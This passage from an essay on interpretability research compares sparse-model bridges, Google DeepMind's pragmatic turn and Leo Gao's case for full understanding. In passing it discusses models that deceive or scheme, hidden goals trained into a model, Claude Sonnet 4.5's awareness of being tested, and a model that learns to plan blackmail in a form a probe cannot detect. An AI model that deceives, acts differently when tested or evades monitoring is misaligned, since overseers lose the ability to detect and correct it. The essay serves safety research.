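They are also trying to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training the two together with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest building a sparse model this way for one important behaviour, such as deception. But a sparse model can show only that a compact mechanism is possible. The ordinary model might deceive in a less compact way, and a bridge that works on typical cases could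 miss this.

### The pragmatic turn and the case against it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks that today's models make possible, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

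The team also tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked at least as well there as sparse autoencoder features. The researchers' partial understanding of the model was enough to be useful.

One critic, replying to the DeepMind post, objected that scientists can rarely say in advance what a deep discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. Leo Gao of OpenAI makes a more specific case for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares it to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run instead of guessing from its output. Full understanding would be most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a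 model could be either scheming or harmless. He also argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

A reader of Gao's essay gives another argument for ambition. If developers keep changing a model until a probe for blackmail stops detecting it, they may end up with a model that plans blackmail in a form the probe can't detect. Researchers who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead. Another reader doubts that anyone could keep enough of a model's detail in mind to rule out hidden structure.

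The pragmatic approach fits the present evidence better, because noticing and explaining can succeed with partial knowledge. But it provides no method for establishing the strongest claim, that a dangerous behaviour is absent. Gao's programme is meant to provide one but is a long way from doing so. He writes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding he can devise, and one of his hopes is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.
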